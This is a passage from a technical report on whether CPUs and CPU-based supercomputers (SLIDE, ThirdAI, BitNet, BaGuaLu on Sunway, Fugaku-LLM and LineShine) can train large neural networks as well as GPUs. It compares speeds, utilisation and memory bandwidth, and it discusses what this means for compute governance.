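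On Amazon-670K, SLIDE finished in about 2 hours and the GPU in 5.5, making SLIDE 2.7 times as fast. Better use of the CPU's caches raised this to 3.5 times, the figure in the paper's abstract. On Delicious-200K, SLIDE was 1.8 times as fast as the GPU without the cache improvements. Accuracy improved at the same rate per round of training in both programs, so SLIDE was faster because each round took less time. When the researchers chose output neurons at random instead of using SLIDE's method, they had to compute 20 per cent of them to get decent accuracy, and the result was still worse than SLIDE's with 0.5 per cent.

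SLIDE computed about 3,000 of the 670,091 outputs for each Amazon example, which cut the arithmetic in that layer about 220-fold. But it ran only 8 to 10 times as fast as TensorFlow on the same CPUs, because most of the theoretical saving was lost to other overheads, mainly waiting for memory. If the 256 examples in a batch chose their neurons independently, they would together need about two thirds of the layer, so the program still has to fetch much of the weight matrix even though it does little arithmetic with each part.

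Most of the gains in the follow-up work also came from changes to how SLIDE used memory. Daghaghi, Meisburger and colleagues (2021), in *Accelerating SLIDE Deep Learning on Modern CPUs*, stored the weights of neighbouring neurons together, used instructions that process 16 numbers at once, and switched some of the numbers to BF16. These changes made SLIDE 2 to 7 times as fast as the original version on the same CPUs, so the "up to 7 times" in their abstract compares two CPU programs. The next table gives speeds relative to a V100 running TensorFlow, so a value above 1 means the CPUs were faster.

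| | Amazon-670K | WikiLSHTC-325K | Text8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible outputs | 670,091 | 325,056 | 253,855 |
| Weights | 103 million | 249 million | 101 million |
| Improved SLIDE, 112 cores | 7.8 | 4.2 | 15.5 |
| Improved SLIDE, 48 cores | 3.5 | 2.0 | 9.2 |
| Original SLIDE, 112 cores | 1.1 | 1.4 | 4.7 |
| TensorFlow, 112 cores | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.89 |

The task in WikiLSHTC-325K is to predict the categories of Wikipedia articles. Text8 is the only language task of the three, and in it the network predicts the two words on either side of a given word. The network has one hidden layer of 200 neurons and learns which words occur together, which is much simpler than writing a paragraph.

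### How much depends on the output layer

In all of these networks, the last layer needs far more computation than the first. An Amazon product has about 75 non-zero features out of 135,909, so the first layer needs roughly 75 × 128, or 9,600, multiplications per example. The last layer needs 128 × 670,091, or about 86 million. Chen and colleagues built hash tables only for the last layer, which accounted for more than 99 per cent of the computation.

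In language models, the weights are spread over fewer neurons. The Falcon-7B matrix described earlier has almost as many weights as the Amazon network's whole output layer, but it feeds only 18,176 neurons. Sakana AI's *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* reports that over 95 per cent of these neurons are inactive for any given word. At 95 per cent, computing only the active neurons would cut the layer's arithmetic 20-fold, compared with 220-fold in the Amazon network. SLIDE's measured speedup fell short of its theoretical saving by a factor of more than 20, and a loss that large would leave a language model with no gain.

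This estimate is rough and may be too harsh. Each selected neuron in Falcon has 4,544 weights to process rather than 128, so the lookups would be a smaller part of the total. But a language model also has attention layers, which relate each word to the others in the text, and the Amazon experiments don't show how SLIDE would handle them.

### How much depends on the GPU

The last row of the table is suspicious because TensorFlow ran nearly as fast on the CPUs as on the V100, a GPU built for dense arithmetic. Either the work did not suit the GPU or the GPU was doing it inefficiently. Daghaghi and colleagues say that they used "out-of-box" GPU results and did not investigate whether SLIDE's algorithm would run on a GPU. They tried TensorFlow's automatic use of shorter number formats, which often speeds up GPU training, but it converted less than 10 per cent of the operations and slowed the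 V100 slightly.

SLIDE's original lead also shrank or disappeared when Daghaghi and colleagues tested it again. On Amazon-670K, the 2019 version beat the V100 by only 10 per cent on 112 newer cores, and it lost on 48 cores. They raised the batch size from 256 to 1,024 because the smaller batches reached a precision of only about 32 per cent, while the larger ones passed 35 per cent. Larger batches let a GPU use each weight more often, which probably explains much of the difference from the original result, although the two teams also used different versions of TensorFlow.

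*Optimizing Deep Learning Recommender Systems' Training On CPU Cluster Architectures* (2020), which studies a different kind of recommendation system, supports the same conclusion. It reports that one CPU socket was twice as fast as a V100 GPU, but adds that fully optimised code could in theory make the GPU two to three times faster, enough to match or overtake the CPU.

In a footnote to his 2022 essay on SLIDE, Jan Hendrik Kirchner objected that the 2019 paper compared a top-of-the-range CPU machine with a mid-range GPU machine, and he found the CPU machine no cheaper. SLIDE did show that a CPU running a much better algorithm can beat a GPU on networks with hundreds of thousands of outputs. A fair test of the hardware would have run the best available algorithm for each chip.

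### ThirdAI

Chen and colleagues planned to extend SLIDE to image networks and to many machines, but its development became mainly commercial. Anshumali Shrivastava, the Rice professor behind the project, founded ThirdAI in April 2021 with his former student Tharun Medini and raised $6 million, according to InnovationMap's *Houston artificial intelligence startup raises $6M in seed funding*. ThirdAI sold businesses a way to train models on CPUs they already owned.

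ThirdAI's software, BOLT, let users choose how sparse a network should be, trading some quality for speed. Its developers designed it for networks with very large output layers, where SLIDE had done well. Search in online shops is one such case, since it has to pick from a huge catalogue. InnovationMap's *How this Houston innovator is making AI accessible, personal, and safe* mentions the retailer Wayfair's site search among the uses.

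The company then tried language models. In September 2023, ThirdAI (2023) announced BOLT2.5B, a modestly sized model with 2.5 billion parameters that it said was the first generative large language model pre-trained only on CPUs. ThirdAI compared it with GPT-2, which OpenAI had released in 2019, so even a clear win would not have shown that BOLT2.5B could match the leading models of 2023. The comparison also gives little evidence about whether the method would keep working in a model a hundred times larger.

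ThirdAI's later history is unclear. A career profile of Medini on Stackforce credits him with leading AI work at the software company ServiceNow, which may mean that he moved on, but it does not establish that ThirdAI closed or that anyone bought it. (The ThirdAI that raised $3 million in February 2026, according to Entrepreneur India's *Deeptech Startup ThirdAI Bags USD 3 Mn to Expand Operations* (2026), is a different company, founded in 2024.)

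### Weights with three values

Another way to suit neural networks to CPUs is to make each multiplication trivial. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft researchers build 1-bit AI LLM with 2B parameters* describes BitNet b1.58 2B4T, a language model with two billion parameters whose weights can only be −1, 0 or +1. Multiplying by such a weight means subtracting the input, ignoring it or adding it. A choice between three values carries about 1.58 bits of information, which gives the model its name. In principle the weights fit into 0.4 gigabytes, a tenth of what a 16-bit format would need.

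The smaller size helps most when a model generates text, because memory bandwidth then limits speed. *1-bit AI Infra* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) presents software that runs these models on ordinary CPUs without changing their output. The work covers only inference.

Training gains much less, because it relies on tiny adjustments that a weight limited to −1, 0 or +1 cannot record. Developers therefore normally keep a more precise copy of every weight, adjust that copy, and round it to three values whenever they run the model. The backward pass still involves large matrix multiplications with ordinary numbers, which developers usually run on GPUs. Microsoft's researchers trained BitNet, which has 2 billion parameters, on 4 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, that takes 6 × 2 billion × 4 trillion, or 4.8 × 10²², operations. A single H100 at 40 per cent utilisation would need nearly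 four years to do this, so a model that runs on a laptop may still have needed a GPU cluster for training.

Hobbyists have trained ternary models entirely on CPUs, but only tiny ones. The demonstration page for *FlashLM v4 "Bolt"* (no relation to ThirdAI's BOLT) describes a 4.3-million-parameter model that runs using only additions and subtractions. Its developer reports training it on children's stories in two hours, using two threads of a free cloud CPU. By the same formula, one pass over its 10.6 million training tokens takes about 2.7 × 10¹⁴ operations. BitNet's training took about 175 million times as many.

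### Sparsity on GPUs

SLIDE's central observation, that most of a network is irrelevant to any one input, has held up well. Developers of large models now routinely use it, but on GPUs.

Their main method is the mixture of experts. Such a model splits some of its layers into separate sub-networks, the experts, and a small network called a router sends each token to a few of them. Suppose a layer has 64 experts and the router picks four for each token. The model then does a sixteenth of the arithmetic that it would do with all 64. In a batch of 16,000 tokens, each expert still receives about 1,000, which the GPU can process as one dense matrix multiplication. SLIDE skips single neurons scattered across memory, whereas a mixture of experts skips whole blocks, so the GPU keeps the regular work that it needs. (The same sparsity also makes these models easier to run on CPUs once they are trained.)

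Chip makers have added support for finer patterns too. PyTorch's *Accelerating Neural Network Training* describes a format in which at most two of every four neighbouring weights are non-zero. Nvidia's GPUs since the Ampere generation of 2020 can skip the zeros, which makes matrix multiplication up to 1.6 times as fast. The strict pattern is less flexible, but it ensures that the hardware can always locate the non-zero weights.

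The irregular sparsity that SLIDE relied on is harder for GPUs to handle. Sakana AI describes how frustrating it is when models do less arithmetic but run no faster. In 2026, its researchers and Nvidia published GPU code that rearranges a language model's active neurons into a form the chip can handle, for both training and inference. If this approach spreads, CPUs will lose part of the advantage that Chen and colleagues claimed for them.

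### A test case for compute governance

In his Alignment Forum post *Compute Governance*, Kirchner used SLIDE to examine the assumption that advanced AI needs specialised chips. He expected from the start that CPUs would probably not make a comeback, but he first assumed the published speeds were accurate and asked what would follow.

One consequence is that existing supercomputers could be used to train AI, since many run on general-purpose processors. Kirchner estimated that Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer, could repeat the training of the Go program AlphaGo Zero in under a week, though he called it a strong assumption that the software would carry over. Intel would also matter, both as a CPU designer and as one of the three companies then running state-of-the-art chip factories. The large second-hand market for CPUs was a further concern.

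Kirchner also suggested that a sevenfold speed-up would bring advanced AI forward by at least six to seven years. This is the weakest step in the essay, because the sevenfold figure compares the new version of SLIDE with the old one. The ratio against the V100 is similar, but it applies to a product recommender, so it can't be carried over to training AI systems in general.

His own doubts were mostly sound. Methods that overturn a field are rare. Three years after the SLIDE paper, few researchers had adopted its method, whereas the transformer, the design behind today's language models, had spread through almost all of AI in about the same time. The right hash function depends on the data, some kinds of network are much less sparse than others, and nobody had shown that the method would work across a machine the size of Fugaku. He still concluded that regulators should watch algorithms and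 new chip designs as well as today's AI chips, and that CPUs might give them another means of control.

Commenters were harsher about SLIDE. One called recommendation models an extremely narrow niche and thought their sparse data should be among the worst cases for a GPU. The largest recommenders, with up to 100 trillion parameters, all relied on AI chips. The commenter was also unimpressed by a 1.6-billion-parameter model that ThirdAI had trained on CPUs, because most of such a model is a lookup table that involves little arithmetic. Kirchner agreed that SLIDE was "probably a dud".

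The more interesting dispute was about algorithms that nobody has invented yet. One commenter argued that a chip tailored to an algorithm will always run it much better than a general-purpose chip. SLIDE had compared a sparse algorithm on a CPU with a dense algorithm on a chip made for dense algorithms, and a chip made for sparse algorithms would presumably beat both. Someone replied that tailoring a chip helps less the more an algorithm branches. Some cryptocurrencies deliberately use algorithms that branch a lot, and despite enormous financial incentives, the best custom chips for them are only about three times better than ordinary ones, whereas custom chips for video compression can be 10,000 times better.

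The first commenter conceded that "much better" had meant perhaps ten times better, but held that algorithms capable of general intelligence would probably contain much parallel work, as SLIDE itself does. The evidence since 2022 favours this view, because matrix multiplication still takes up most of the running time of the most capable models, and even their sparsity comes in blocks that suit a GPU. Strong AI programs can, however, depend on branching and irregular memory access, as Pluribus does.

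On this view, a developer would build general AI on ordinary hardware only if that were both possible and necessary. It would be possible if a new algorithm needed little enough computing power. It might be necessary if there had not yet been time to produce a chip for the algorithm, which takes a year or two, or if a treaty restricted specialised chips. With such a treaty, compute governance would itself create the demand for CPUs. A tenfold penalty is a good reason to avoid CPUs in an open market, but a well-funded developer who could not get AI chips might accept it.

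## Language models trained on the Sunway and Fugaku supercomputers

A government that cannot buy enough GPUs may already own a very large supercomputer that doesn't use them. China's new Sunway machine and Japan's Fugaku, both built mainly for scientific simulation, each have more than 100,000 processors, and researchers have used both for language models. On the Sunway machine, a training system called BaGuaLu ran a model with 14.5 trillion parameters at about a billion billion operations per second. The Fugaku project was slower and its model was about a thousand times smaller, but that model, Fugaku-LLM, was finished, and anyone can download and test it.

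### The processors

Each of Fugaku's 158,976 nodes contains one A64FX, a chip that Fujitsu developed with the research institute RIKEN. *Digital transformation of droplet/aerosol infection risk assessment realized on "Fugaku"* (2021) describes the A64FX as a general-purpose CPU. The chip runs standard Arm instructions and has 48 cores for computation, plus four for the operating system. It differs from ordinary server chips of its time mainly in its wide vector units and its 32 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the kind that AI chips use.

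The Sunway machine's SW26010-Pro is further from an ordinary CPU. According to *Closing the "Quantum Supremacy" Gap* (2021), the chip has six groups of cores, each with one management core that directs a grid of 64 smaller computing cores, for a total of 390 cores. Each computing core has 256 kilobytes of fast local memory. Programmers have to divide the work among these small cores to get most of the chip's speed, so moving ordinary software to the machine takes considerable effort. Morgan (2026), in *A Deep Dive On China's "LineShine" All-CPU, Exaflops-Class Supercomputer*, calls the chip a hybrid, which seems fair because it is roughly a CPU and an accelerator on one piece of silicon.

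| | SW26010-Pro | A64FX | Nvidia H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak at 64 bits, trillion operations per second | 13.8 | 3.4 | 34 |
| Peak at 16 bits, trillion operations per second | 55.3 | 13.5 | 989 |
| Memory bandwidth, gigabytes per second | 307 | 1,024 | 3,350 |
| 16-bit operations per byte of bandwidth | 180 | 13 | 295 |

Both supercomputer chips are four times as fast in 16-bit arithmetic as in 64-bit, as would be expected from vector units, which fit four 16-bit numbers in the space of one 64-bit number. The H100 is 29 times as fast in 16-bit arithmetic as in 64-bit because its matrix units work on short numbers. An H100 has the peak speed of about ten A64FX chips in the 64-bit arithmetic normally used for simulation, but of 73 in 16-bit arithmetic.

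By Moreira's count, the ratios in the last row mean that the A64FX can keep its arithmetic units busy with matrices as small as about 53 by 53, while the SW26010-Pro needs matrices of about 720 by 720. Fugaku is therefore strong in memory bandwidth but weak in the arithmetic needed for training.

The whole of Fugaku peaks at about 2.1 exaflop/s in 16-bit arithmetic (an exaflop/s is 10¹⁸ operations per second), equal to about 2,200 H100s. The Sunway machine, with 102,400 nodes, equals about 5,700. Frontier developers use tens of thousands of AI chips, so even a national supercomputer without GPUs is small by their standards. But Fugaku uses 30 megawatts of power, according to Fujitsu's Shirahata (2025) in *Fugaku-LLM*, slightly more than Sastry and colleagues calculated for 20,000 H100s before cooling and networking.

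### How BaGuaLu spread a model over the Sunway machine

In 2022, Zixuan Ma and colleagues described BaGuaLu, which used over 37 million cores. At 390 cores per processor, that is about 95,000 processors, or most of the machine. They reported a speed of about 1 exaflop/s with a 14.5-trillion-parameter model and claimed the system could handle 174 trillion parameters.

No single node could hold such a model during training. Training commonly needs about 16 bytes of memory per weight to store the weight, its gradient and several running values. At that rate, 14.5 trillion weights need 232 terabytes, which would fill more than 2,400 Sunway nodes of 96 gigabytes each, before counting the intermediate results.

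BaGuaLu's mixture-of-experts design made it possible to divide the model in two ways at once. Nodes kept copies of the layers that every token passes through, but they held different experts. One step of training with this arrangement goes as follows:

1. Each node runs its own batch of tokens through its copy of the shared layers.
2. The router chooses experts for each token, and the node sends the token's list of numbers to whichever nodes hold those experts.
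3. Those nodes do the calculation and send the results back.
4. In the backward pass, the error follows the same routes in reverse. The nodes then average their gradients for the shared layers, so that all copies stay identical.

Only a small part of the model has to exist on every node. The drawback is that in the second and third steps, almost any node may need to send data to almost any other. *Deep Learning-Enabled Supercritical Flame Simulation at Detailed Chemistry and Real-Fluid Accuracy* (2025), from a later project on the same machine, reports that the network is oversubscribed by 16 to 3, which means that every 256 nodes share 48 connections to the rest of the machine. If all 256 nodes send data to distant nodes at once, each gets less than a fifth of its normal bandwidth.

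Uneven demand for the experts can also stop a whole run, because the device that holds an expert can run out of memory if too many tokens in a batch choose it. In *BaGuaLu-2*, Zhai, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured the imbalance on a newer system with GPUs. It stayed below a factor of 1.2 in 97 per cent of training steps but reached 2.6 in the rest. With an existing training system on 512 GPUs, each crash delayed training by 284 seconds, as long as 16 normal steps.

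### A speed record or a useful model?

BaGuaLu's main results are its training speed and maximum model size, neither of which shows that the model became good at anything. A few training steps are enough to measure speed, but training a useful model requires enough data and weeks or months of stable operation.

The parameter count is also a poor guide to how much a model was trained. In a mixture of experts, a developer can greatly increase the parameter count by adding experts while hardly changing the arithmetic per token. Filling a machine's memory with 174 trillion weights shows that the memory and software can handle a model of that size. Training all those weights well would take far more text, because each expert learns only from the tokens routed to it.

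The speed is more informative. About 95,000 SW26010-Pro chips have a combined 16-bit peak of 5.3 exaflop/s, so BaGuaLu reached roughly 19 per cent utilisation. That is respectable for a first attempt across nearly a whole machine whose network was not designed for this traffic. If the researchers could have sustained that speed, they would have matched the training compute of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model (about 3 × 10²³ operations), in three and a half days.

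GPT-4 would have been much harder to train on the Sunway machine. The Fugaku project's 2023 presentation to Japan's education ministry, Tokyo Tech's *スーパーコンピュータ「富岳」政策対応枠における大規模言語モデル分散並列学習手法の開発について*, put GPT-4's training at an estimated 3 × 10²⁵ operations. At BaGuaLu's speed, that would have taken about 350 days of uninterrupted running. So the machine was probably fast enough to train a model of GPT-4's scale if its owners had used it for nothing else for a year, but BaGuaLu did not test whether it could run for that long.

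### Why Japan trained on Fugaku

Tokyo Tech, Tohoku University, Fujitsu and RIKEN began the Fugaku project in May 2023, and three other partners joined that August. Tokyo Tech's Japanese press release, *スーパーコンピュータ「富岳」で学習した大規模言語モデル「Fugaku-LLM」を公開* (2024), explains that the latest GPUs were hard to obtain in large numbers, and presents training on Fujitsu's own CPUs as important for Japan's economic security.

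Shirahata also gives a more technical reason. The team wanted to reach 10²³ operations, the scale at which some researchers had seen language models acquire new abilities. He calculates that ABCI, one of Japan's largest GPU supercomputers, would fall short, with 2.2 × 10²² operations in a single day on 4,352 GPUs, while Fugaku could manage 1.2 × 10²³ in almost six weeks on 10,000 nodes. At those rates the GPUs would have been nearly eight times as fast, so Fugaku's advantage was the extra machine time it offered.

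Fugaku had not been prepared for training language models, and the software initially reached 10 per cent of the machine's theoretical peak performance. The team aimed for 50 per cent, which would have cut the time to train a model on the scale of GPT-3 from 155 days to about 30, using a fifth of the machine.

### Rewriting the matrix software

Programs for training neural networks rely on libraries of routines written for particular chips. Nvidia and Intel supply such libraries for their own processors, but no library made good use of the A64FX's vector instructions. Fujitsu therefore extended Intel's library, oneDNN, to Arm processors before the language-model project. On an older image-recognition network, the new version ran 9.2 times as fast as the basic mathematical routines. For Fugaku-LLM, the partners also had to port Megatron-DeepSpeed, a program that divides large language models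 among many processors.

Matrix multiplication on the A64FX still achieved anywhere from 10 to 87 per cent of the chip's 32-bit peak, depending on the size of the matrices. One cause was that PyTorch, the underlying AI software, gave each multiplication to a single core. The language model often needed only six multiplications at a time, which left 42 of the 48 cores idle. Fujitsu's replacement method lets a group of cores share each multiplication, and this alone improved training as a whole by 25 per cent.

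### Rewriting the communication

The larger problem was moving data between nodes. In a test with a 13-billion-parameter model, about 90 per cent of the time went on communication and on waiting for it. The test divided the work in three ways:

- **Tensor parallelism** split each weight matrix among six nodes.
- **Pipeline parallelism** split the model's layers into eight consecutive stages.
- **Data parallelism** gave different text to 64 copies of the model.

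One copy therefore occupied 6 × 8 = 48 nodes, and all the copies together used 3,072. After each batch, the copies have to add up their gradients, an operation called all-reduce. The project did this in a ring, where each node passes data only to the next node. The table shows the process for three nodes with three gradient values each. Node A sends to B, B to C, and C to A.

| | Node A | Node B | Node C |
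|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1, 2, 3 | 4, 5, 6 | 7, 8, 9 |
| After one step | 1, 2, 12 | 5, 5, 6 | 7, 13, 9 |
| After two steps | 1, 15, 12 | 5, 5, 18 | 12, 13, 9 |
| After four steps | 12, 15, 18 | 12, 15, 18 | 12, 15, 18 |

In the first step, A sends its 1 to B, which adds its own 4 to get 5. B then sends the 5 to C, which adds its 7 to get the total of 12. The other two values travel round in the same way, and two more steps deliver the finished totals to every node. All the nodes send data at every step, and none has to collect all the values.

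A ring works best when each node is directly linked to the next one in the physical network. Fugaku's network, Tofu Interconnect D, connects the nodes in a six-dimensional grid whose ends join up. With the default numbering, consecutive nodes could be several hops apart, and their messages would compete for the same links. The team renumbered the nodes so that the ring followed one continuous path through the grid. They also sent data both ways round the ring at once and did the additions while data was still being transferred.

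### What the speed-ups amounted to

Tokyo Tech's English announcement, *Release of "Fugaku-LLM"* (2024), reports that matrix multiplication became six times as fast and communication three times as fast. Shirahata reports that the time for matrix multiplication fell from 110 seconds to 18. These figures apply only to parts of the job. If communication takes 90 per cent of the time, tripling its speed makes the whole job at most 2.5 times as fast, and even infinitely fast arithmetic would save only the other 10 per cent.

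Overall efficiency rose much less than sixfold. Shirahata reports an increase from 10 to about 20 per cent in tests with a 30-billion-parameter model. The team had already claimed 25 per cent in the project's 2023 slides, so the later, lower figure probably comes from a different test. Both figures are well below 50 per cent. These percentages are also measured against the chip's 32-bit peak, which is half its 16-bit peak. Shirahata lists stable training with 16-bit numbers among the problems the team faced.

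### The finished model

Fugaku-LLM has 13 billion parameters. The partners trained it from scratch on 13,824 nodes with 380 billion tokens, about 60 per cent of them Japanese. (The Japanese release rounds the total to 400 billion.) By the usual rule, training took

6 × 13 billion × 380 billion ≈ 3 × 10²² operations,

less than a third of the 10²³ that the team had hoped for. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, is about 5 × 10²⁶, one of the largest published for any model. That is some 17,000 times as much. All of Fugaku, at 20 per cent of its 32-bit peak, would need more than 70 years to do it.

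Pre-training lasted about two months and averaged 5.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. Fifteen H100s at 40 per cent utilisation could have done the same work in that time, so each H100 would have replaced more than 900 Fugaku nodes. The gap combines a 73-fold difference in peak speed with a roughly 13-fold difference in utilisation, since the run averaged only 3 per cent of the nodes' 16-bit peak.

This comparison probably understates the hardware's performance, because two months is a round figure and may include interruptions. If the nodes had run steadily at the 20 per cent that Shirahata reports, training would have taken about 18 days, and roughly 300 nodes would have matched one H100. That ratio is still well within Khan and Mann's range for the advantage of AI chips over CPUs.

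Fugaku-LLM averaged 5.5 on the Japanese MT-Bench, a benchmark that scores answers out of ten. Tokyo Tech calls this the best result among open models trained on original data produced in Japan. That category excludes Japanese models made by further training a foreign model such as Meta's Llama, which was how most Japanese developers worked. Fugaku-LLM scored 9.18 in the humanities and social sciences, so its average in the benchmark's seven other categories must have been only about 5. It was a working model, but far from the frontier in 2024.

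The project used less than a tenth of Fugaku, which suggests that the full machine could have done far more. In *Japan Gets An LLM Compliments Of Fujitsu And RIKEN* (2024), The Next Platform guessed at a model with 150 billion parameters and 4.37 trillion tokens. Training it would take the full machine nearly two years, even if the extra nodes caused no additional delay. The guess multiplies both the project's parameters and its tokens by 11.5, the ratio of the full machine to the part used. Training compute depends on the product of the two, so it would grow about 132-fold with only 11.5 times as many nodes.

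### What the two centres have done since

Published work on both machines has continued to combine neural networks with simulation. The flame study used deep learning on both Sunway and Fugaku to speed up calculations of burning fuel. On Fugaku, *Scaling Neural-Network-Based Molecular Dynamics with Long-Range Electrostatic Interactions* (2025) simulated how molecules move. *Large-scale Neural Network Quantum States for ab initio Quantum Chemistry Simulations* (2025) used transformers to study electrons, but these transformers represent each item with a list of 64 numbers, compared with 4,544 in Falcon-7B. Such projects suit a supercomputer because much of the work is still simulation, and they provide little evidence about whether one could train a large language model.

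For large models, researchers in both countries are turning to GPUs. Jidong Zhai of Tsinghua University worked on BaGuaLu and is also an author of BaGuaLu-2, which runs on 12,288 GPUs from an unnamed vendor. Zhai and colleagues report 2 exaflop/s with a model of about a trillion parameters, twice BaGuaLu's speed with roughly an eighth as many processors. Each GPU does about 16 times as much useful work as a Sunway chip did. Roughly a factor of nine comes from the higher peak speed and the rest from better utilisation. (Like its predecessor, BaGuaLu-2 is a test of speed and stability, and the paper gives no benchmark scores for the model's answers.)

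RIKEN has also decided to use GPUs in Fugaku's successor, FugakuNEXT. In August 2025 it announced that Nvidia would join the design work and that Nvidia's GPUs would run alongside Fujitsu's CPUs from about 2030. The Fugaku-LLM team had recommended something similar in its 2023 slides, where Tokyo Tech argued that a new machine would need high memory bandwidth in any case, and that its speed at low-precision arithmetic would decide whether it could compete.

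## LineShine, the all-CPU supercomputer of 2026

While the BaGuaLu and Fugaku-LLM teams were turning to GPUs, the National Supercomputing Centre in Shenzhen was building LineShine, a much faster machine with no GPUs. In June 2026, LineShine took first place on the TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers, with 13,789,440 CPU cores and a speed of 2.198 exaflop/s (TOP500, 2026). In November, TOP500 reported no change in the top ten.

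Two research groups have trained neural networks on about 90% of LineShine, at more than 1 exaflop/s. This is the best evidence so far that CPUs can train large networks quickly. However, LineShine's processor, the LX2, is a CPU only in a broad sense, because it gets most of its speed from matrix units.

### The LX2 processor

An LX2 has 304 cores that run standard Arm instructions, and each core has a vector unit and a matrix unit. *CerebroSim* (2026), which describes a brain simulator developed on LineShine, reports that the machine has 22,680 nodes with two LX2s each. That makes 45,360 processors, whose total core count exactly matches the TOP500 entry.

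The matrix unit works like the one in Moreira's diagrams, but on larger blocks. It multiplies each of eight 64-bit numbers by each of eight others and adds the products to running totals, which takes 64 multiplications and 64 additions. If every core does this once per clock cycle, at 1.55 billion cycles per second, the chip's speed is

304 × 128 × 1.55 billion ≈ 60.3 trillion operations per second.

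*Transforming the Use of Earth Observation Data* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports the same 64-bit peak, so the advertised speed assumes that the matrix units are always busy. *Matrix-PIC* (2026), a simulation study on an early LX2 system, reports that the matrix unit is about four times as fast as the vector unit. A program without matrix instructions can therefore reach only about 15 trillion operations per second, little more than the older Sunway chip's 13.8 trillion.

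Each LX2 processor has 32 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory in its package and 256 gigabytes of ordinary memory outside it. The high-bandwidth memory delivers up to 4 trillion bytes per second, more than the H100's 3.35 trillion. At its 16-bit peak of 240 trillion operations per second, the LX2 can perform 60 operations for each byte this memory delivers, compared with 295 for the H100. Moreira calculates that matrices of about 240 by 240 are large enough to keep the LX2's arithmetic units busy.

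Using all that bandwidth is difficult because the chip is divided into eight clusters of 38 cores, each with its own 4 gigabytes of fast memory. Zhang and colleagues found that a cluster could read its own memory at 450 gigabytes per second, another cluster's memory on the same piece of silicon at 230, memory on the other piece at 170, and memory on the node's other processor at 45. Programmers therefore have to place data near the cores that will use it.

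Every node has a network connection of 1.6 terabits per second, according to *Extreme-Scale Linear-Scaling Kohn-Sham DFT at 100 Million Atoms* (2026), a study of electrons in materials. The network hardware sits in the processor package and can read either kind of memory directly, without a core copying the data first.

### First in one number format, fourth in another

The TOP500 ranks machines by their speed on Linpack, a test that solves equations in 64-bit arithmetic. Two companion rankings use the tests HPCG and HPL-MxP. HPCG works with sparse matrices, which are mostly zeros, and the computer spends most of the test waiting for data from memory. HPL-MxP solves the same kind of equations as Linpack, but the computer may do most of the arithmetic with numbers of fewer bits and then refine the answer to 64-bit accuracy.

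| Test | LineShine's speed, exaflop/s | Rank in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Linpack, 64-bit | 2.198 | 1 |
| HPCG, 64-bit | 0.022 | 1 |
| HPL-MxP, mixed formats | 7.92 | 4 |

LineShine also kept first place in HPCG in November. Jon Peddie Research (2026) puts its theoretical 64-bit peak at 2.736 exaflop/s, so it reached about 80 per cent of its peak in Linpack and less than 1 per cent in HPCG, which is normal for HPCG. Global Times' *China's LineShine retains top supercomputer ranking in the world* (2026) reports that the second-placed El Capitan, an American machine with AMD accelerators, reached 0.017 exaflop/s in HPCG.

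LineShine ran only 3.6 times as fast with mixed formats as it did in Linpack. TOP500 calls this gain comparatively modest and takes it as a sign that the machine has no dedicated low-precision accelerators. But the gain is close to the most the LX2 can achieve, because the chip's 16-bit peak is four times its 64-bit peak.

The H100 speeds up far more than the LX2 when it works with shorter numbers. Nvidia lists the H100 at 67 trillion 64-bit operations per second with its matrix units (the 34 trillion quoted earlier is for its vector units). An LX2 therefore has about 90 per cent of an H100's speed in 64-bit arithmetic but only 24 per cent in the 16-bit arithmetic of neural networks, so a place at the top of the TOP500 is weak evidence of a machine's value for AI.

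The all-CPU design also uses little extra energy in 64-bit arithmetic. The speeds and power figures below come from Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026), and the last column divides one by the other.

| System | Main processors | Linpack, exaflop/s | Power, megawatts | Billion operations per second per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine | CPUs only | 2.198 | 42.2 | 52 |
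| El Capitan | AMD chips combining CPU and GPU | 1.809 | 29.7 | 61 |
| Frontier | AMD CPUs and GPUs | 1.353 | 24.6 | 55 |
| Aurora | Intel CPUs and GPUs | 1.012 | 38.7 | 26 |
| JUPITER | Nvidia chips combining CPU and GPU | 1.000 | 15.8 | 63 |

LineShine is 15 per cent less efficient than El Capitan and twice as efficient as Aurora. These systems differ in age and manufacturing technology, which may affect efficiency as much as the choice between CPUs and GPUs.

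### Training an image model on 40,960 CPUs

Zhang and colleagues trained a model that reconstructs satellite images from heavily compressed versions. A satellite sends down a tiny part of the information in each image, and the model fills in the rest using what it learned from earlier images of the same places. In one example, 652 terabytes of images shrank to 139 gigabytes. Zhang and colleagues report that software for classifying land cover lost about 1 per cent in accuracy when it worked from images compressed ten-thousandfold.

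The largest run used a model with 6.3 billion parameters on 20,480 nodes, or 40,960 processors. It sustained 1.54 exaflop/s in BF16, which is 15.7 per cent of those processors' peak. Zhang and colleagues describe this as the full machine, but the TOP500 core count implies another 2,200 nodes. Utilisation would be 14.2 per cent if measured against the peak of all 22,680 nodes.

Most of the effort went into software. The next table shows how the time for one training step of the same model on a single node changed.

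| Change | Seconds per step afterwards | Speed-up from this change |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point, with the vendor's maths library | 51.3 | |
| Better use of the fast memory | 26.3 | 1.9 |
| New matrix and vector routines | 7.7 | 3.4 |
| Faster communication | 6.1 | 1.25 |
| Less waiting for PyTorch | 5.0 | 1.2 |

The fast memory was too small to hold all the data, so the researchers measured which calculations gained most from it. Moving the inputs and outputs of the backward pass through an attention layer from ordinary to fast memory cut the pass's time from 38 to 19.5 milliseconds. The forward pass through an ordinary weight matrix improved only from 6.2 to 5.4 milliseconds. They therefore used the fast memory for attention outputs in the forward pass and for nearly everything in the backward pass.

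The matrix routines have two versions, one for tall blocks of numbers and one for wide blocks. The program uses whichever version lets the cores reuse more of the data already in their caches.

The last change was to move PyTorch's preparation of operations to a separate thread. PyTorch has to prepare each operation before the hardware can start on it. In a GPU server, the CPU can prepare the next operation while the GPU works on the current one, but in LineShine the CPUs have to do both jobs. Preparation took about 24 per cent of the running time before the change and 2 per cent after it.

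Even after all this, the forward and backward calculations alone ran at 2.16 exaflop/s, or 22 per cent of peak. Communication and other delays reduced the overall speed to 1.54 exaflop/s, about a fifth of LineShine's speed on the HPL-MxP benchmark.

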